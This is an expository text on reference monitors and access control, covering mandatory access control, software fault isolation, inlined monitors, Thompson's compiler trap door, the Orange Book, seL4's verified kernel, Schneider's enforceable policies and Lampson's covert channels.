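Both schemes assume that people make the changes, but in practice programs make them on people's behalf. Suppose Adams runs a forecasting program that Baker wrote. The program has Adams's permissions, so it can add Baker to the people allowed to read the target list, or copy the list into a new file that Baker can read. The monitor allows this because Adams has the right to do it, so Baker can get the target list without anyone altering or bypassing the monitor.

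This happens because Adams's control over the file is discretionary, meaning that the creator of an object decides who else may use it, and any program Adams runs has the same power. Under nondiscretionary control, which later writers usually call mandatory control, somebody else sets limits that neither Adams nor Adams's programs can change. Saltzer and Schroeder say that organizations want such limits mainly because they need to run complicated programs from outside suppliers, and few can afford to audit them all or write their own. Fear of disobedient employees is not the main reason.

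The simplest remedy is to deny borrowed programs the right to change permissions. The forecasting program then can't add Baker to any access list, but it could still copy the target list into a file that Baker may already read, so a mandatory scheme also has to restrict writing. In the version that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, the system labels both files and running programs with compartments, such as "new product" or "pricing policy." A program may read a file only if it has clearance for all of the file's compartments, and it may write only to files whose compartments match its own exactly. When a program broke the writing rule, one scheme automatically added the missing labels to the output, while another, by Bell and LaPadula, treated the attempt as an error and stopped the program. Under either scheme, a person rather than a program has to decide when to remove a label.

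Mandatory rules can coexist with discretionary ones. The system keeps two sets of permissions and allows access only if both permit it, so employees can share files freely within a department but cannot give access to anyone outside it.

### Checks inside the program they constrain

In all these designs, the check runs somewhere the program cannot write to, usually in hardware or in a more privileged part of the system. That separation adds time whenever a program crosses the boundary. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) addresses applications that load small pieces of code written by other people. The POSTGRES database, for example, let users supply their own code for new data types, and a fault in that code could corrupt the database. Putting each piece in a separate process would contain the damage, but a call between processes enters the kernel,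 copies the arguments, saves the registers, switches memory maps and leaves the kernel, then repeats the work on the way back. Wahbe and colleagues estimated that such a call takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as an ordinary call within one program.

Software fault isolation keeps the untrusted module in the application's address space but changes the module's instructions. The module gets one segment for code and another for data, and all addresses in a segment share the same upper bits. Before each instruction that writes or jumps to an address known only at run time, the compiler inserts two more. One clears the address's upper bits, and the other replaces them with those of the module's own code or data segment.

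In decimal terms, suppose the module's data segment covers addresses 70,000 to 79,999. If the module tries to write to 31,234, the inserted instructions change the address to 71,234. The write still happens and may corrupt the module's own data, but it can't change data outside the segment. A slower version with four inserted instructions stops the program instead, which helps a programmer find the fault.

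A hostile module could try to jump past the inserted instructions, straight to the write. Wahbe and colleagues guard against this by reserving a few of the processor's registers, which only the inserted code may change. The write takes its address only from a reserved register, so a jump straight to it still uses an address that earlier inserted code has forced into the module's data segment. The module also can't erase the checks in its code, because it can write only to its data segment.

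The module also has to leave its segment sometimes, to return a result or request a file, and it can do so only through a table of approved exits that it can read but not change. Wahbe and colleagues' prototype also converts the module's system calls into requests to trusted code, because the module could otherwise interfere with other code by closing its files, even without writing to its memory.

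Nobody has to trust the compiler that inserted these instructions, because a separate verifier reads a module's machine code when the system loads it. The verifier finds every instruction that changes a reserved register and checks that the register holds a valid address again before the module can use it or jump elsewhere. If the verifier can't establish this, it rejects the module. It applies the same test to machine code that an attacker produced with a modified compiler or wrote by hand.

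The inserted instructions slowed a set of C programs by an average of about 4 percent on two kinds of workstation. One program slowed by more than 12 percent and a few ran slightly faster. Wahbe and colleagues conjecture that this variation came from changes in how instructions happened to fit into the processor's fast memory. These figures are for protecting writes and jumps only, which keeps a module from damaging other people's data but still lets it read everything in the application's memory. When the compiler also protected reads, the average slowdown rose to about 22 percent on one machine and 18 percent on the other.

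In exchange, calls between modules became much faster. On one workstation, a protected call took about 1.1 microseconds, compared with about 205 for a round trip between two processes through the operating system's own channel. In POSTGRES, fault isolation added 1.7 to 5.7 percent to the running time of four database queries. Wahbe and colleagues estimated from the number of calls that separate processes would have added 19 to 39 percent, though an operating system with faster communication between processes would have narrowed the gap.

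The method also assumes that every instruction has the same length, so that the verifier and the processor agree about where each one begins. Instructions on Intel's x86 processors vary in length, so a jump into the middle of one can make the processor read the remaining bytes as a different instruction that the verifier never examined. McCamant and Morrisett, in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*, adapted the method to such processors by placing code in aligned blocks and allowing jumps only to the start of a block. Course notes from the University of Washington list later versions for ARM processors and for operating system kernel extensions, as well as verifiers that researchers have proved correct.

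### Inlined monitors and proofs

Software fault isolation enforces one kind of rule, that a program must stay within a given area of memory. *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) applies the same idea to security policies more generally. SASI modifies a program's machine code before it runs so that the program carries out the monitor's checks itself, an approach called an inlined reference monitor. Erlingsson and Schneider built prototypes for Intel x86 and the Java virtual machine's instruction set.

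Suppose a program may not send anything over the network once it has read the target list. A rewriter adds an instruction after every read of the list to set a flag, and a test before every send that stops the program if the flag is set. Policies enforced this way can also refer to events inside the program that no system call reveals, such as a call to a particular procedure, and the test runs without a switch into the kernel.

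The flag now needs the same protection as the descriptor register, because a program that could turn it off would be free to send. Java's rules prevent a program from making up a memory address and writing to it, so the rewriter can put the flag in a variable that the program has no way to name. Ordinary x86 code has no such rules, so the rewriter must also confine the program's writes and jumps, much as software fault isolation does.

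An inlined monitor adds some running time at each test, but a more serious difficulty is finding every place that needs a test. Vanoverberghe and Piessens point out in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language* that intercepting every relevant event is not trivial in a modern object-oriented language. A call may name one procedure but run another chosen at run time, so a rewriter that searches only for the name will miss some calls. Unless a separate verifier checks the rewritten program, the rewriter must also be trusted, and a mistake in it can break the policy.

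Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, adds no run-time checks. In their paper *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, the operating system's kernel publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants to run code inside the kernel supplies the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof once, and if the proof is valid, the code runs at full speed. The kernel doesn't need to know who wrote the code, and it doesn't rely on signatures or a third party's word.

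Tampering with the code or its proof in transit does not let an attacker violate the policy. Validation will normally fail, and if it succeeds, the altered code has a valid proof and therefore still obeys the policy. The kernel has to trust only its own proof checker and the policy it published.

The code's supplier has to produce the proof, which is the hard part. Necula and Lee tested this approach on packet filters, short programs that decide which network messages an application should receive. Lee (1996) reports that one part of the file, which grows with the number of different proof rules used, took up a third of the total for these filters. He expected that share to fall for larger proofs and considered the validation times low. Packet filters are a favorable case because they are small and have simple safety rules.

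With these techniques, a check can be part of a program's code and still be outside the program's control. The instructions that confine a POSTGRES extension are in the middle of its code, but the extension can't alter them, skip them or put false values in the registers reserved for them. On the Burroughs 6700, by contrast, the circuits that checked references were physically separate from the user's program, but the program could reach some of the data they relied on. A monitor in a separate process would have the same weakness if the program it watched could edit its configuration file.

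### The tools that build the monitor

Anyone who can change the monitor before it starts running doesn't need to attack it afterward. Anderson acknowledged that the Air Force could use programmers with security clearances to write an application, but the software underneath it might still contain a trap door. That software includes the compiler, which translates source code into the machine code that the computer runs.

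Two years later, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, the officer who had commissioned Anderson's study, pursued this point in a security evaluation of Multics. Most of the Multics supervisor was written in PL/I. An attacker who altered the PL/I compiler could make it recognize when it was compiling part of the supervisor and add a trap door to the machine code, leaving no trace in the supervisor's source code. The compiler was also written in PL/I, so it could add the same alteration to new versions of itself.

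Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the attack famous in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, where he explained it using the Unix C compiler.

1. He changes the compiler's text so that, when it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret password of his own. Anyone who reads the compiler's text can see this.
2. He adds a second change, so that when the compiler compiles itself, it inserts both changes into the new copy.
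3. He compiles this version, installs the resulting machine code as the official compiler, and deletes both changes from the text.
4. From then on, the clean text of the compiler produces a compiler with the trap door, and the clean text of the login program produces a login program that accepts his password.

Thompson concluded that reading source code, however thoroughly, cannot protect people who use untrusted tools. A reference monitor built with an untrusted compiler could pass a complete source inspection and still contain an unchecked path.

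Verifiers that read machine code reduce the risk from a trap door in the compiler. If the compiler leaves out some of the instructions that confine an untrusted module, Wahbe and colleagues' verifier will reject the module, because it examines the compiler's output. But the verifier is also compiled, and a trap door inserted into it at that stage would let every module through.

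## Verifiability: a check small enough to be proved correct

Even a monitor that checks every access and that no program can tamper with can contain a bug. Suppose a bug makes it approve any request for a file whose name has exactly 256 characters. Adams and Baker might use the machine for years without finding out, because nobody gives files such names. If the bug had locked Adams out of the target list, he would have complained right away. Ordinary use exposes bugs that wrongly refuse access, but somebody has to look for the ones that wrongly grant it.

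Verifiability is a reason for economy of mechanism, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of keeping the design small and simple. A patient reader can check every branch in a few thousand lines of code for access the program shouldn't grant, but nobody can do that for a whole operating system. In *seL4*, an overview of a small kernel he helped to build, Heiser (2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, so he expects them to contain thousands of bugs, even if programmers have improved since that estimate. By the same rule, a monitor of 10,000 lines would have 10 to 30 bugs, and an attacker may need only one, but people have some hope of finding them all in a program that small.

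### Why breaking in proves so little

In the 1970s, owners and manufacturers often hired a tiger team to attack a system and then repaired whatever it found, which was cheaper than inspecting the system closely. As Anderson had warned, a team that found nothing proved little. Manufacturers still advertised a failed attack as a strength of the product, Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir of his years in security research and at the Defense Department's computer security center. A new team could generally get into such a system within a couple of weeks.

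Repairs didn't help much either. Schaefer says patched systems were easier to penetrate the next time, because the patches generally introduced new flaws and the penetration teams soon learned to attack them first. Some clients refused to believe a penetration report until they watched a remote user take over their machine. Others decided an attack was too obscure for anyone to try.

By 1980 researchers had programs that searched code automatically for common kinds of flaw. Walker notes in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* that a clean result from such a search doesn't show that a system deserves trust. He adds that a fence only has to delay a burglar until the watchman comes round, whereas an intruder who knows of a software flaw can use it quickly and repeatedly with little risk of detection.

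IBM's VM/370 gave each user a virtual machine. Its hypervisor, the program that ran those machines, was small, with a simple model and a good structure for its time, but a joint tiger team in the early 1970s still gained full control of it. Many of the flaws came from the hardware's design rather than from coding errors, because the hypervisor faithfully imitated IBM's S/370 hardware, including its weaknesses.

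### Deciding what has to be right

The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware and software whose failure can break the policy. It is usually larger than the code that compares requests with the rules. It also includes the program an administrator uses to edit the rules and the login program, which gives the monitor the user's identity.

Hardware can enlarge the trusted part further. On the DEC PDP-11, a popular 1970s minicomputer, input and output devices had direct access to memory, so a faulty or hostile device driver could use a disk to overwrite the monitor. Walker explains that every driver therefore had to go into the trusted part. Honeywell's Level 6 minicomputer, with an optional protection module, checked devices' memory accesses like any others, so its drivers could stay outside.

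According to Schaefer, researchers replaced the term "security kernel" with "trusted computing base" because they had trouble limiting these kernels to code that enforces access rules. A scheduler, which decides which program runs next, enforces no such rule, but it needs to know about programs at every level of secrecy, and one program could exploit that to signal to another. The scheduler therefore mattered to security, and moving it out of the kernel slowed the system without removing the danger. Researchers also began calling such systems "trusted" instead of "secure."

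Schaefer regrets the change from "security kernel" to "trusted computing base" because he considers the new term vague and thinks adopting it meant giving up Anderson's third requirement. A security kernel is small by definition, whereas every system has a trusted computing base, which may contain millions of lines of code. But he also thinks Anderson's panel was wrong to equate smallness with simplicity. When some companies capped the length of a module, their programmers cut long routines into pieces that called one another, which made the code harder to follow. The Defense Department's later standard required a mechanism "of sufficiently simple organization and complexity" to analyze.

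### The first security kernels

The Air Force and MITRE, a nonprofit research company, began building security kernels in 1973, a year after Anderson's report. In 1974 UCLA started one for virtual machines on the PDP-11, and MIT, Honeywell and MITRE spent the next two years designing one for Multics. The System Development Corporation, whose staff had helped to break VM/370, began rebuilding it around a kernel in 1976, as KVM/370. In 1977 the Defense Department launched the Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS), intended for production use. Two companies drew up competing designs, and in May 1978 one of them, Ford Aerospace, won the contract to build its design.

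In the common plan Walker describes, the kernel ran directly on the hardware and did the checking. An emulator ran above it and offered applications the system calls they already knew, which in KSOS were those of Unix. A mistake in the emulator could crash a program, but it could not give the program access to a file that the kernel had refused it.

The KSOS builders wrote a formal specification of the kernel's interface and proved that it enforced a suitable security policy before writing the code. Walker ranked the risk of error at each step from the policy to the hardware. He rated the specification and the program code riskiest, because both were complex and an error in either would damage security directly. He rated the choice of policy and the compiler as moderate risks, and the hardware as a low one. Builders could only test the compiler, because verifying one was beyond the methods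 of the day.

Speed was a persistent complaint because each call between modules or privilege levels used extra instructions. Designers who wanted to avoid these calls put more code on the privileged side. Schaefer calls this a fundamental clash between performance and the principle of least privilege. He gives no timings, and says only that performance was less than satisfactory in two early systems that the military put into service, a version of Multics and ADEPT-50.

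Some researchers questioned whether the check needed to be small and separate. They expected that computers would soon be able to prove an entire operating system correct, so that each module could do its own checking without the overhead of calling a central kernel. SRI International's design for a Provably Secure Operating System took this approach. The study was influential but left open how to set up the system's first capabilities and how to tell whether a given distribution of them was secure. The proof tools took longer to develop than these researchers had expected, which the Defense Department soon acknowledged in its own standard.

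### The Orange Book

Walker saw that manufacturers wouldn't build trusted systems while the Defense Department couldn't say what it would accept. In August 1983 the department responded with the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for its cover. Government evaluators would examine a product free of charge and place it in one of seven classes. Schaefer, a principal author, says Roger Schell argued for a short ordered scale because procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but had no expertise in comparing technical designs.

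| Class | What it added | Candidate named in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | nothing; for products that failed | |
| C1 | user login, and owners' control over access to their files | Unix |
| C2 | a record of what each user did | IBM's RACF add-on |
| B1 | labels and mandatory control for some subjects and objects | GCOS with added security |
| B2 | mandatory control throughout, and a model of the policy | Multics |
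| B3 | evidence of meeting the reference monitor requirements | a redesigned Multics |
| A1 | formal verification of the design | KVM/370, KSOS, Honeywell's SCOMP |

A1 added almost no features to B3, but it required a formal model of the policy, a formal specification of the trusted computing base's interface, and a demonstration by formal methods that the specification satisfied the model. The builder also had to formally analyze covert channels (indirect ways for programs to signal to each other) and protect the product on its way to the customer. The delivery requirement addressed Anderson's concern about computer sites that installed manufacturers' updates without question.

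A1 did not require a proof that the code matched the specification. The 1982 draft had reserved a further class, A2, for systems with such a proof, but named no candidate. A2 was dropped in January 1983 because it made no sense to define a class that nobody could reach.

### Why so few systems reached the top

The evaluations were slow. The people who wrote the criteria found that they disagreed about what their own wording meant, so the evaluators issued formal interpretations, which took weeks, months or sometimes years and tended to add requirements. Manufacturers often needed an answer before they could settle a design, and Schaefer says that some killed their projects because the hardware had become obsolete while they waited. Products that passed were several releases behind the versions on sale.

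The all-or-nothing classes also produced odd results. KVM/370 met A1's requirements for architecture and formal verification but would have received a D. Its kernel couldn't see what individual users did inside a shared virtual machine, so the system lacked the individual accountability that even C2 required.

Some buyers required too little assurance and others too much. One procurement officer refused to let the Air Force specify a B2 system, because only Multics qualified and the requirement would therefore be anticompetitive. Other customers insisted on A1 for sites where B1 would have been enough because every user had clearance for nearly everything, and at least one demanded A2. Users found the mandatory rules confusing. Schaefer could not persuade most of the security center's own office chiefs to use the products on its approved list. A generation later, he wrote, essentially no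 commercial systems in use had protection equal to a B2 Multics or to GEMSOS, an A1 system. Schaefer was an insider with regrets, but his account suggests that uncertain rules and indifferent customers did at least as much damage as the difficulty of the mathematics.

### seL4, from specification to C

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, report a machine-checked proof that covers 8,700 lines of C code, to their knowledge the first for a complete general-purpose kernel. seL4 is a microkernel, so it keeps in privileged mode only what cannot work elsewhere. It manages memory protection, threads, messages between programs, and the capabilities that control access. File systems and nearly all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs.

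The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel, and the scheduler shows how they differ.

1. The abstract specification states what the kernel does. For scheduling, it allows the kernel to pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread.
2. The executable specification states how. It searches queues from the highest priority down and takes the first thread that is ready. The team wrote this version in the programming language Haskell, tried it out on simulated hardware, and translated it automatically into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs.
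3. The C code does the same with arrays and pointers. Programmers wrote it by hand for speed, and because the software that runs Haskell programs is much larger than the kernel and would itself have needed verification.

Klein and colleagues then proved that each version refines the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the higher one rules out. They define a relation R that pairs states of the detailed version with states of the abstract one. Whenever R pairs a detailed state s with an abstract state σ, and the detailed version can move from s to s′, the abstract version must be able to move from σ to some σ′ that R pairs with s′. If this holds for every move, it holds for any sequence of moves. The executable specification refines the abstract one, and the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

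For the scheduler, this means showing that the thread at the front of the queue is one that the abstract version could have picked. But the queues repeat information that the kernel also stores with each thread, so the team had to prove that the two always agree and that no other code could accidentally break that agreement. About 80 percent of the properties in the proof concern invariants like this one, facts that every operation must preserve. These invariants help explain why, as Heiser reports, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification would roughly quadruple the work.

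The team designed the kernel to keep these facts few and simple. It runs with interrupts mostly disabled and checks for them at a few chosen points, so other code seldom runs in the middle of an operation. The programmers also avoided some features of C, including goto statements and calls through function pointers.

The proof models user programs as arbitrary changes to whatever memory they can reach, so the theorem covers every possible program, including hostile ones no tester has thought of. In 2021 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to take over a drone running seL4, and none succeeded. By Anderson's reasoning, that result would be weak evidence of security without the proof.

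Testing had found 16 bugs before verification found about 460 more, according to a presentation by NICTA (2009), the Australian research institute where the team worked. About 160 of the 460 were in the C code, or about 18 per 1,000 lines, and the rest were split equally between the design and the specification. The project took about 25 person-years, including 12 on the kernel's proof and 10 on reusable tools. The developers put its cost at $6 million, against $87 million for a certification at level EAL6 of the Common Criteria, the Orange Book's international successor. That comparison favors their own work and sets a first research project beside a commercial process with different paperwork.

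According to Heiser, the initial proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script, more than 20 for each line of C. Unlike the kernels of the 1970s, seL4 did not give up speed for assurance. Klein and colleagues, who based it on the L4 family of microkernels, found its performance comparable to that of other fast kernels in the family.

### What the proof assumed, and what has changed

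The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. It also left out about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the management of the processor's caches, which store copies of recently used data for fast access.

The team has since removed the compiler from this list for some processors. Separate tools prove that the compiled machine code means the same as the C code in the proof. This limits Ken Thompson's attack from the previous section, because if a compiler inserted a trap door into seL4, the machine code would do something that the C code doesn't, and the comparison should fail. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this result for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors. Someone still has to trust the proof checker, but Isabelle can export its proofs for a small, independent program to check again.

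Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe further results in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, including proofs that the kernel enforces access control and controls the flow of information between programs. By 2026 the proofs came to well over a million lines. In March 2026, Heiser expected a proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors by the middle of the year. The company Proofcraft has since finished it, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. The notes for seL4 version 16.0.0, released on July 22, 2026, list a new correctness proof on 64-bit RISC-V for the version of the kernel that rations processor time among programs. Work on the same proof for 64-bit Arm continues.

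The same release fixed a potential crash on 32-bit Arm. If a program used an out-of-date capability to request cache maintenance, the kernel didn't check whether the memory was still in use. The 2009 proof had assumed that cache management was correct, so this was a plausible place for a bug. Verification still covers only a single processor core, and Heiser says its guarantees no longer hold if the chip itself misbehaves.

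### Correct enforcement of the wrong rules

Suppose an administrator means to let Baker read the weather file but types "read" into Baker's cell for the target list. A verified monitor will let Baker read the target list every time. *The Proof*, from Heiser's research group Trustworthy Systems, makes the general point that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean."

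Errors can also arise above the code, in the specification or in the policy that a particular owner sets up. The specification may describe a kernel that can't keep programs apart. Heiser notes that nobody can prove a specification meets every expectation, because those expectations are informal, but it is possible to prove that it has particular properties. The proofs of integrity and confidentiality do this, and they also apply to the C code because it refines the specification. seL4 leaves policy to programs outside the kernel, so Klein and colleagues could prove that the mechanism for allocating memory works without proving that anyone's allocation policy makes sense. They acknowledge that the program making the allocation decisions remains part of the trusted computing base.

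Walker thought the choice of policy fairly easy to understand and rated its risk as moderate, but the history of the Orange Book is less reassuring. At class B3, the Orange Book required that owners be able to list people denied access to an object as well as people allowed it. It overlooked the case in which a user's name is on the permitted list and one of her groups is on the forbidden list. Schaefer says that, as far as he knows, nobody ever settled this satisfactorily. A builder could have proved that a kernel implemented either answer, but the proof couldn't have established which one the owner wanted.

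### Whether the requirement survived

Smith (2012) reviewed Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles and concluded that some had "failed to thrive." Least privilege and open design were still in common use, but simplicity, complete mediation and psychological acceptability no longer played a central role. He saw "no real market for simplicity," because companies sell new versions by adding features and much free software grows the same way. He thought complete mediation was sensible but obsolete, because a modern network spreads its decisions over firewalls, spam filters and antivirus programs. *Security Design Principles*, a longer version of the article, gives the example of an infected email. The filter that admits its packets can't recognize a virus, so it passes the message on to other servers that can.

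Smith surveyed a dozen textbooks and looked for principles that described current practice, but a principle can disappear from practice and still be right about what goes wrong without it. Saltzer kept both economy of mechanism and complete mediation among the security principles in a 2009 textbook with Frans Kaashoek, though the two also advised "sweeping simplifications," which Smith takes as an admission of how complex systems have become.

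The seL4 developers reply more directly that the system can be large if the part everyone must trust is small. An owner who needs Linux can run it in a virtual machine on top of seL4, where a fault in its millions of lines can't reach programs outside that virtual machine. The same reasoning would allow a small gate around a very large language model. Heiser's group applies this reasoning in LionsOS, an operating system for devices such as payment terminals, which it builds from separate modules, most with fewer than 500 lines. A second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver for one network controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. The group expects to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027.

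Linux inside a virtual machine still has Linux's faults, though. An attacker who takes it over gets whatever files and connections the designer gave that machine, just as the KVM/370 kernel could not control what users did to one another inside a shared virtual machine. The designer has to divide the system so that each part holds little worth stealing. Heiser, who has an interest in promoting seL4, admits that this has taken rare expertise. The carmaker NIO has used seL4 in its vehicles since 2024, but he says that most successful projects have either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university.

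## What even a perfect monitor cannot enforce

Even a reference monitor that checks every access, resists all tampering and has a machine-checked proof of correctness cannot enforce some policies, because it watches one run of a program, one step at a time, and can only allow the next step or stop the program. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies the policies that such a monitor cannot enforce. The result applies to every mechanism that works this way, including security kernels and firewalls, a class Schneider calls execution monitoring.

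### Policies that a single run can break

Schneider defines a policy as any test that the whole set of a program's possible executions either passes or fails. An execution is the sequence of steps, possibly infinite, that the program takes in one run. An access matrix is a policy in this sense, and so are rules like "nobody can learn the target list from this program" and "everyone who asks for the printer eventually gets it."

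Write P for the policy and Π for the set of executions that a program can produce. A monitor that can only watch and stop has to work with policies that meet three conditions:

- *Each execution passes or fails on its own.* There is a test p on single executions such that P(Π) is true exactly when p(σ) is true for every execution σ in Π. The monitor has only the current run to go on, so it can't apply a rule that compares runs.
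- *Later steps cannot repair a violation.* If a finite execution τ fails p, then τ followed by any further steps also fails. The program might end right after τ, so a monitor that let τ through in the hope of a later repair could be left with a violation.
- *Every violation happens at some finite point.* If σ fails p, then for some number i the first i steps of σ already fail. Otherwise there is no moment at which the monitor should act.

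A policy that meets all three is a safety property. The term comes from the study of concurrent programs, where it means that a specified bad thing never happens. Access control is a safety property because if Baker's program reads the target list, the violation occurs at that step, and nothing the program does afterward can undo it.

Schneider proves that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. They can't enforce every safety property, however. A monitor can always be stricter than the policy requires, since ruling out more executions never violates a safety property. But too much strictness can block useful programs, and a monitor that lets no program run would satisfy every one of these policies.

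### An automaton for the secret file

The flag that an inlined monitor uses to enforce this rule is a simple case of what Schneider calls a security automaton. Such an automaton has a set of states Q, a set of starting states Q₀, a set of input symbols I (the steps the monitor can observe), and a transition function δ that gives the possible next states for each state and step. The monitor keeps track of the set of current states. When the program is about to take step s, the monitor replaces this set with the union of δ(q, s) over every current state q. If the new set is empty, the policy forbids the step and the monitor stops the program.

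The rule "no sending after reading the secret file" needs two states and starts in "unread":

| Current state | Program reads the target list | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| unread | go to "read" | stay in "unread" | stay in "unread" |
| read | stay in "read" | no next state, so stop the program | stay in "read" |

Suppose Adams runs Baker's forecasting program under this automaton. The program sends a request for today's weather readings, and the monitor allows it because the state is "unread." The program then reads the target list, which changes the state to "read." Its computation doesn't change the state, but when it tries to send its results to Baker, the table has no next state for that action, so the monitor stops the program before the message leaves.

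Anderson's monitor is also a security automaton. Its state is the access matrix, and it allows a step only if the matrix contains the necessary right. A step that grants or removes a right changes the state. In theory, an automaton may need an unlimited number of states, for example to enforce a rule that some value always equals the sum of all its earlier values. Schneider expects that the policies people want in practice will need only modest storage.

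### Monitors that can edit

Many real monitors can do more than stop a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also suppress a step while letting the program continue, or insert a step on the program's behalf. They call this model an edit automaton. They require it to be sound, meaning that what actually happens always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run unchanged if the run already obeys the policy.

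Suppose a program moves money between accounts in a database, and the policy requires a matching credit for every debit. A debit alone violates the policy and a later credit repairs it, so this isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the program must either block every debit or risk the program quitting between the debit and the credit. An edit automaton can withhold the debit and report to the program that the debit succeeded. It carries out both steps once the program requests the credit, and if that request never comes, the debit never takes effect. Ligatti and colleagues compare this with the way databases record a transaction's intended changes before making them.

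Ligatti and colleagues call the policies that this technique can handle renewal properties. An infinite run obeys a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings obey it. For example, a program that makes transfers forever obeys the debit rule at the end of each transfer, and the monitor can then release the steps it has been holding. They prove that an edit automaton can enforce any renewal property, as long as doing nothing is acceptable and a computer can decide whether a given finite run obeys the policy. Every safety property is also a renewal property, so edit automata can enforce strictly more policies than Schneider's monitors.

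The proof assumes that the monitor can imitate the result of any step it withholds. It can do this for a database change but not for an email. If the program waits for a reply, the monitor must send the message to get one, and it cannot take the message back afterward. The assumption also fails for steps whose effect depends on when they happen.

### Guarantees that something will happen

One possible rule is that everyone who asks for the printer eventually gets it. However long Adams has waited, he might still get the printer a minute later, so no finite wait breaks the rule. Rules like this, which any finite run could still go on to satisfy, are called liveness properties.

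Schneider gives an example from electronic commerce. Once a customer has paid, an automaton can stop the seller's program from doing anything except delivering the service. But the program can also do nothing, which leaves the customer without the service and doesn't violate the automaton's rule. A monitor that can only stop programs therefore cannot enforce the policy the customer wants, that payment guarantees service.

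Edit automata can enforce some of these rules. For example, they can enforce the rule that a program must eventually write an audit record, by holding back everything the program does until it writes one. But they cannot enforce the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program might open A, open B, close A, reopen A, close B, reopen B, and so on forever. It closes every file it opens, but at least one file is always open after the first step. A monitor that waits until all files are closed will hold back this legitimate program forever. If it releases the steps earlier, the program may stop and leave a file open.

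Adding a deadline, such as a 60-second limit on waiting, turns the printer rule into a safety property, because a violation then occurs at a definite moment. A monitor still can't enforce the rule, because time keeps passing after it stops the program. If the deadline is 60 steps of the program instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before the sixtieth step passes, although the person waiting still won't get the printer.

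### Leaks through permitted steps

Secrecy fails Schneider's conditions for a different reason, which is easiest to see in a problem from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). A customer gives confidential data to a service, a program that somebody else owns, and wants to confine the service so that it can't pass the data to its owner or anyone else. Wrong answers from the service would at least give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak will generally leave no sign.

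Some of the leaks Lampson lists are obvious, such as writing the data to a file in the owner's directory or sending the owner a message. Mandatory rules block these, but a program can also signal with steps that those rules allow. Suppose the system prevents any file from being open for reading and writing at the same time. Baker creates three files, "data," "sent" and "received," which his forecasting program may read. While Adams runs the forecasting program on the target list, Baker runs a second program of his own, and the two pass one bit as follows:

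1. The forecasting program opens "data" for reading if the bit is 1 and leaves it closed if the bit is 0. Then it opens "sent."
2. Baker's second program keeps trying to open "sent" for writing. When the attempt fails, the bit is ready, so it tries to open "data." Failure means 1 and success means 0. It then opens "received."
3. The forecasting program finds that it can't open "received," which tells it that the bit has arrived, and it closes "sent."
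4. The second program finds that it can open "sent" again and closes "received." Both programs are ready for the next bit.

The forecasting program has only read files that it is allowed to read. Lampson proposes that the system give the reader a private copy whenever another program tries to write to the file, so that the writer cannot detect that the file was being read.

A service can also leak data without using files. Its owner has to receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the service can encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill can reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The service can also vary its disk use while the owner's program measures how slowly the computer responds. Other users' work adds noise to this signal, but Lampson points out that a suitable code can still transmit data reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the service has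 any effect on performance. He calls this kind of path a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information.

Lampson's safest rule is to forbid a confined program from calling any other program, but he considers this impractical because even an ordinary request to the supervisor can leak information. His alternative is to let a confined program call only programs that the customer trusts or that run under the same confinement. The customer must also decide in advance what the service will put into every remaining channel. The customer computes the bill from published rates, as in a purchase order, and the service may refuse the job. To prevent leaks through performance, the supervisor must make the service follow a schedule the customer specifies, by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses.

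Lampson thought this was simple in principle but might be inefficient, so he also suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that a system could close the storage and billing channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably. Lampson also doubted that anyone would have a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

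### Why secrecy needs more than one run

Even a monitor that observed every channel could not always tell from a single run whether a program reveals a secret. Suppose the target list contains one secret bit. One program always prints 0, and another prints the secret bit. When the bit is 0, both programs print 0, but only the second has revealed the secret. Their outputs would differ only in another run, where the bit is 1.

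Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a policy that applies to a whole set of executions a "hyperproperty". Their main example is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed in 1982. It requires that nothing people with high clearances do can affect what people with low clearances observe. In a deterministic system, this means that for every execution t there must also be an execution t′ that contains no secret inputs and has the same public inputs and outputs as t. Whether t is acceptable therefore depends on whether t′ exists, so no test on single executions can express the rule.

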